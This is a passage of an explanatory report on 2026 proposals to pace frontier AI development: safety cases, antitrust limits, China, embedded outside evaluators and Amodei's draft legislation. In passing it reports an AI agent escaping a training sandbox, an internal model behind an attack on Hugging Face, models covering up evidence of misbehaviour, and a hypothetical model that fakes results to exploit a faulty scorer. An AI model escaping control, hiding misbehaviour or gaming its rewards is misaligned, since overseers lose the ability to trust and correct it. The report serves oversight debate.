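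Infobae also pointed out that Anthropic's only commitment to act alone was to let others monitor it, while slowing down depended on other people. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that, in mid-September, no company that supported the plan had named a model it would delay or said whether it meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations. Anthropic did not announce delays of its own until November.

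### Where the other leaders stood

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. His reply, reproduced in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier* (2026), does not mention limits on progress or an agreement with China. OpenAI was already calling for mandatory national regulation before Amodei's essay appeared (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 9 September).

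Pachocki had signed a letter that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down by itself. Within weeks, the company where he was chief scientist paused some of its own training. The pause is compatible with the letter, since a company may stop for two weeks after an accident and still be unable to stay behind its rivals for a year.

Musk replied "Dario is right" but offered no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* therefore cautioned against reading either his reply or Altman's as a full endorsement of the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By the end of the month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for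 Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main dissenter. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September, in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model. His example suggests that a company can hold back a product when it finds a problem, but it does not address the concern in the July letter, which Meta's chief scientist had signed, about research speeding up inside every company at once.

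### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

OpenAI made the most specific proposal of the period on 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to models that are still in training and may never be deployed.

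OpenAI's guidelines for such a case have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of misalignment incidents. For Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, engineers might have to argue that the sandbox cannot reach the internet, citing the network's configuration and the results of attempts to break out. They might then show who would receive an alarm overnight and what the company learned from the last escape.

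IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, gives more operational detail. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review a run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run would pause automatically. A rule like this could have shortened the delay on 20 September if staff were slow to acknowledge the alarm, but not if they acknowledged it promptly and then took two hours to decide.

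Developers would also need to be able to trace every later use of a model that turned out to be misaligned. Companies use models to generate training data and to score other models' answers, so a fault in one can spread to its successors, and stopping the faulty model's own run would not fix them.

The proposal applies to the stage at which several of the year's incidents happened, and it slows only the runs that a developer cannot justify. Its weakness is that the reviewers, who can veto a run, all work for the developer. They have colleagues waiting for the run and, very possibly, shares in the company. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Mowshowitz did not know whether the proposal would be enough,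 but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

### Competition and antitrust law

The companies' most common explanation for not slowing down sooner is that their rivals would overtake them. Axios described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each slow down or carry on. If one slows, the other gains customers by carrying on. If one carries on, the other must do the same or fall behind. Each therefore carries on whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed.

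There is some historical support for this pessimism. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, with the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article's explanation is that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of planned share listings.

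Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would let each company know whether the others were keeping their promises. He also wrote that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace development, since it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had a clear lead at the end of September, could voluntarily hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Such a conditional promise requires the leader to give up little, and it shows rivals that they would not immediately lose ground by holding back too. But it would restrict only releases unless the company also slowed its research.

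An agreement between the companies could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of their effect or purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

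A pacing agreement looks like one of the per se offences. If three cement makers agree to produce less cement, they have restricted output, and the Supreme Court has called such restrictions "paradigmatic examples" of what the Act forbids. Three AI companies that agree to improve their models more slowly could be doing the same thing. Holland & Knight think that if a court classified the agreement as a bare restriction on output, a safety justification probably wouldn't make it lawful. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, offers only partial protection.

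Companies are therefore in a much safer legal position if they jointly pay for safety research and each set their own timetable than if they promise to slow down together. But the safer arrangement leaves out the slowdown that Amodei's plan calls for. He acknowledged the difficulty and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. A statute could avoid the problem altogether, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

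Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an exemption as "a ruse". A broad exemption would be dangerous, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could easily discuss prices too. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the exemption to specified safety measures, requiring officials to attend the discussions, and having a record published. It would still have to trust the officials to recognise when a safety measure was really a commercial one.

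### China and Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay. He told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The New Indian Express reported that he also called fear of AI a "hoax". Companies can admit evaluators without his support, but an antitrust waiver, a federal law and a treaty with China all need the government, and most of the slowing depends on those.

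Beijing was no more welcoming. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing associated the calls for a slowdown with a "Cold War playbook". Its hostility is understandable, since Amodei was inviting China to slow down together while also proposing to widen the gap between them. He had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's output.

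A pacing agreement would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express pointed out that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance. A first AI agreement might likewise cover something visible, such as large chip purchases, and leave the speed of self-improvement for later.

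The United States may be able to slow down without such an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, questions whether Chinese companies would then keep up their present speed. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, but the leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. By one estimate, Chinese companies recover about six and a half months through distillation. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would slow down too.

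ChinaTalk adds that giving up computing power reduces capability less than one might expect, because each step in capability requires multiplying the computation used for the one before. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13. By this rough calculation, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. If distillation remained as useful as before, their actual lead would shrink from about six and a half months to about three.

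That is a large loss, but the United States would still be ahead. ChinaTalk concludes roughly the same about limits on computing power or automated research. It is more optimistic about delays in release, which it says might even widen the gap. The estimates rest on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps. China also appears to be closest to the United States in programming by AI agents, the ability that matters most for automating research, so an average lead of seven months may overstate the room to slow down in the area where slowing down would be most useful.

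### Self-interest and the companies' authority to set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but objected to letting the people with those incentives decide how fast to go. Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary for his newsletter, Karpf wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. A delay would not by itself have slowed any training, but it would have deprived Anthropic of money for chips and spared it new owners who expect growth.

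Karpf also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. If an invited evaluator finds that a company has broken its promise, the evaluator can publish the finding, but the company can apologise and continue.

Amodei can fairly answer that he asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory and to regulate the whole industry. But other critics object to regulation itself. Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers who could not afford to comply. Decades ago, the economist George Stigler argued more generally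 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Rules that applied only to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but one that came close to the frontier would suddenly have to pay for evaluators and safety cases. Legislators could reduce that burden by charging the largest companies for the inspectors. They could also keep those companies from drafting the rules, which would partly answer Karpf's objection too.

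## Embedded evaluators: outside assessors inside AI companies

The first step of Amodei's September plan was to give outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. It was the only step that a company could take by itself. A pacing agreement would mostly restrict work done in private, so without these assessors, only the company would know whether it had kept a promise to slow down. Amodei therefore considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. He also wants them to confirm that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models.

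### Three tasks and the access they need

Amodei gives the evaluators three tasks: verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment in both the training process and finished models.

For the first task, an evaluator might investigate the escape at OpenAI on 20 September, when the run continued for more than two hours after the alert despite OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms. With the alarm records and the staff's messages, the evaluator could find out whether the rule applied, who saw the alert and why they waited. At Anthropic, an evaluator could check what a new model did during its 14-day wait, and whether engineers had labelled ordinary capabilities research as safety work.

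Companies now choose when to disclose incidents and how much to tell. An evaluator who heard about an escape on the day it happened could report it without waiting for the company to disclose it.

Assessing alignment during training means looking for the causes of a model's behaviour. Suppose Heron learned to fake results because a faulty scoring program rewarded it for doing so. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might miss the cheating. With access to the scoring program and the logs of Heron's attempts, the evaluator could find the fault, then look for other models trained on the same tasks.

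This work requires more than access to the model. Anthropic says embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. To investigate an incident, METR also wants to read transcripts of the agents' actions, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

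### What testing from outside misses

Outside testers used to have far less access. In 2024, external groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro for Google could send requests to an early version for several weeks and lower its safety filters, according to Google's technical report, quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. They had "black-box" access, meaning they saw the model's answers but not how it worked or how Google had made it. The table compares this access with what an embedded evaluator could see if a company kept the promise in full.

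| Stage | Outside tester of the finished model | Embedded evaluator with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nothing while it happens | Start and stop dates, computation, training data |
| Reinforcement learning | Only habits that survive into the finished model | Tasks, scoring, logs of the model's attempts, security alarms |
| Testing | The tester's own results | The company's results too, including tests that failed or that staff repeated |
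| Internal deployment | Nothing | Who uses the model, for what, and with which permissions |
| Commercial deployment | How the product behaves | Incident reports and the reasons behind the decision to release |

The difference is greatest for internal deployment. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack only inside the company, so nobody testing its products would have found it. METR had already argued, in a January 2025 post in its *Updates*, that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

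Outside tests still have advantages. Many groups can run them on a released product, repeat one another's work and publish whatever they find, without negotiating terms with the company.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, communications with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic's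 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

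Other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

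METR did its most revealing work at Anthropic under an earlier arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers examined data on training, computation and unreleased models and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called this work separate from the embedded evaluators but a good illustration of why they are useful.

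In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

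Nobody could have learned this by testing Claude from outside, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate of the speed-up was also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

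McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, making the risk worse. That is a good reason in this case, but it also means the public will find it hardest to check findings about recursive self-improvement, the main thing pacing is meant to slow.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI began with a small pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators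 could not independently disclose any redactions.

After Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
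- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
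- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can treat what employees tell it as a lead, but can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

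Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices and was glad OpenAI had made the agreements voluntarily. But he did not think they fulfilled Altman's pledge, because the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first of Amodei's three tasks. The agreements also do little for the second task, since METR asked to analyse internal incidents and was given a single training run instead. They mainly serve the third task, assessing alignment.

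Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further and called the agreements a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, so they have a grievance as well as inside knowledge. The firings might also make other employees careful about what they tell evaluators.

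### Whether trade secrets and cost explain the shortfall

One explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes employee-like access expensive and annoying to provide.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But some facts, such as a model's architecture, can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If a model worked better by doing more of its reasoning in numbers and less in readable text, its design would be worth copying, but the model would also be harder to monitor.

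There is less evidence on cost. Visiting evaluators need escorts, equipment and time from senior researchers, who have little to spare. But OpenAI already spends heavily on monitoring its training, so it could presumably afford to host a few more evaluators.

Neither reason fully accounts for OpenAI's terms. Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets and still gave METR office space, internal tools and permission to talk to staff. An evaluator could also report whether employees followed the 30-minute rule without revealing anything about how to build a better model. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for this work are not yet settled. That may be so, but a company might also want to avoid a public record of the promises it has broken.

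### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place supervisors on site to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. According to Clubic, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect mainly for legal reasons, as Karpf objected. In the United States, bank examiners work for agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the agencies can take testimony under oath. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank or remove its managers. A bank cannot choose its examiners, negotiate what they inspect or dismiss them.

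AI evaluators have only the powers that a company grants by contract. They can ask for a document but cannot compel anyone to produce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Most importantly, an evaluator who sees a dangerous training run cannot stop it. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do.

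AI evaluators can speak more freely than bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential. METR can publish what it thinks of Anthropic, and a bad report could lead customers to leave, investors to ask questions or legislators to act. However, this pressure works slowly, while an escaped agent can do damage within hours.

Giving METR the power to halt a run would also let a private nonprofit make decisions worth billions of dollars without answering to voters or courts. A government agency could instead hold that power and act on evaluators' reports, but it might act too late. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

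### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a government requirement. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Anthropic says it pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

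The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that hired no auditor would face no legal penalty, though it would be embarrassed and might displease the president.

The accord also appears to demand less than Amodei did. A company could keep a promise to partner with auditors by letting one visit once a year and read selected documents, without giving the auditor ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's claim plausible, which suggests that the accord is a much weaker commitment.

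The accord also differs from Amodei's plan in why it uses outside assessors. In his plan, evaluators help make a joint slowdown possible, while the Trump administration and AI companies have promoted independent evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing its development. A company can therefore admit evaluators and still develop its next model as fast as it likes.

### Confidentiality, numbers and false assurance

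Companies fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a small internal group. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects secrets, but it may keep evaluators from recognising that two companies have the same problem.

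The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with staff inside several AI companies would be an attractive target for spies.

Very few people can do this work, either. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and he contrasts them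 with the teams of examiners and decades of established procedure at large banks.

A small team can still be useful if it chooses what to check. Financial auditors check only a sample of transactions, but the prospect of a check encourages people to keep honest records of the rest. This works only if the company cannot predict the sample. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one run that both sides agreed on beforehand, so it does not give staff on other runs this reason to keep honest records.

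People may also conclude that a company is safe because METR has an office there. METR has had this problem before. After testing early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it insisted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not think it had "audited" either model. The work had been an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement and had not provided meaningful oversight. In 2024 Barnes warned that policymakers might be relying entirely on safety tests that did not exist yet, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The tests have improved since then, but models have also become more likely to defeat them. METR wrote in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would also mislead an evaluator who relied on the company's logs.

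METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would openly describe the scope of its work and its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Publishing these limits with the results helps careful readers, but headlines rarely mention them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It has also been willing to criticise a company that gave it access, publishing its view in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about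 automated research (METR, 2026).

Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test if the joint business counts as significant. In Accenture's favour, it has a large staff and a reputation to protect, and there are few donor-funded nonprofits.

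Even an evaluator with no financial ties depends on the company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and might not invite back one that causes too much trouble. METR kept its place at Anthropic after its public criticism, but a less famous organisation could not count on the same treatment.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the regulators would work out how to achieve and check them. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but if companies could still choose among licensed ones, they might choose the most lenient.

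Assigning evaluators to companies would address that problem directly. An agency would collect a fee from every frontier company, use those fees to pay the evaluators, and decide which company each one assesses. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a plant met the legal limit when it did not. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly chose some factories to have auditors assigned to them, paid those auditors from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

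Pollution is easier to measure than alignment, and Gujarat had many more auditors than the AI industry has. An agency with only a few qualified organisations to assign could not rotate them often. It would need its own experts to check the evaluators' work, and enough independence that a government could not send friendly evaluators to a favoured company.

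## Amodei's November 2026 proposals for law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 a law that would let government, as well as the company, stop a dangerous training run. Currently, an evaluator inside an AI company can report such a run, but only the company can stop it. Amodei calls his proposal "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and it would bind only companies at or near the frontier.

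Amodei's September plan relied heavily on agreements between companies. In November he still welcomed voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord, but he argued that one company breaking its word could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

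### The five principles

Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the principles in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train the model or use it internally, as well as at release. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, regulators can block its release, training or internal use.
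3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors access like an employee's, whether or not it would have chosen to.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** When a frontier model has significantly greater capabilities, its developer waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
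5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. The new proposal would require them earlier, before the stage at which most of the year's known incidents happened. It would probably have covered the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

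Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments, but doubts that any wording of the requirement could stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

Regulators could block a model under either the testing rule or the pacing rule, but on different grounds. Suppose tests show that Heron, the invented model from the earlier examples, could break into a bank's network. Under the testing rule, the regulator would have to conclude that Heron posed an unacceptable risk. Under the pacing rule, the regulator could block Heron if it had passed the hacking threshold and its developer's monitoring and security had not kept up. The developer would then have to improve them before continuing, even if nobody could say how likely a disaster was.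 Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

Amodei also says federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under his proposals, a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points.

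Amodei still opposes a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country paused together, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support that. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would discover that it could not.

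### Blocking models or limiting computing power

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes two ways legislators could slow capabilities. They could limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or prohibit companies from training or deploying models that reach a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the prohibition. Neither UA.News nor Diario TI gives his reason, but the preference fits the rest of his argument. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally, even after the careful ones have adequate safeguards, while the prohibition affects only companies with inadequate safeguards, which can resume sooner by improving them.

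Computation is also only a rough measure of capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that developers can derive a small model from a large one, which gives it much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Two equally capable models could therefore fall under different rules.

A capability threshold is hard to apply to training because there is no model to test before training starts. To block a run for crossing the threshold, the regulator would have to forecast what the run will produce or interrupt it to test the unfinished model. The developer and the regulator could disagree in good faith about the forecast, and the developer would usually have more data.

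Regulators would also need an agreed measure of capability. Amodei praised OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI calls it the closest equivalent to an IQ for models and has promised to publish its results regularly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity may also miss some of the most dangerous skills, because a model can become a much better hacker through reinforcement learning without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

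OpenAI published its own plan a few hours after Amodei's essay. The plan, which resembles his pacing rule, would require a company to show that it has protected itself against the risks of one level of capability before it moves to the next. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What Anthropic did without a law

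Anthropic took several steps toward the five principles, and Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The most costly is probably the delay of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Amodei says the delay is needed to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and denies that any incident prompted it.

Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued in that time, though, and he acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Those moves could slow capabilities research for longer than the postponement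 does, if the staff do not return to their old teams in January.

The staff who remain must use restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data for anything that might teach a model to misbehave. Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). General release of new frontier models is on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

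Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, saying it was meant to strengthen protection against theft of its model weights. This doesn't settle the motive, but the explanation deserves more weight in a prospectus than in an essay, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can expect lawsuits.

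Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own waiting period over time, according to The Straits Times.

### How much a waiting period delays the next model

Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away. How well the wait would work depends on what a company can do during it. The numbers below are a hypothetical example.

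Suppose Heron's developer could build a successor in *d* days with Heron's help, but has to wait *w* days before using Heron for this research. It keeps working in the meantime with its older model, which does research at a fraction *r* of Heron's speed. During the wait, the older model therefore gets through as much work as Heron would do in *rw* days. That leaves *d − rw* days of work for Heron, so the whole cycle takes:

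*w + (d − rw) = d + w(1 − r)* days

If the successor would take 120 days without a wait, the cycle lengthens as follows.

| Older model's speed compared with the new one's (*r*) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 123 days | 132 days | 138 days |
| 0.5 | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| 0 (the older model is no help) | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |

When the older model is nearly as good as Heron, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 15 per cent, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by about 2 per cent. The wait has a large effect only when the new model is much better at research than the older one.

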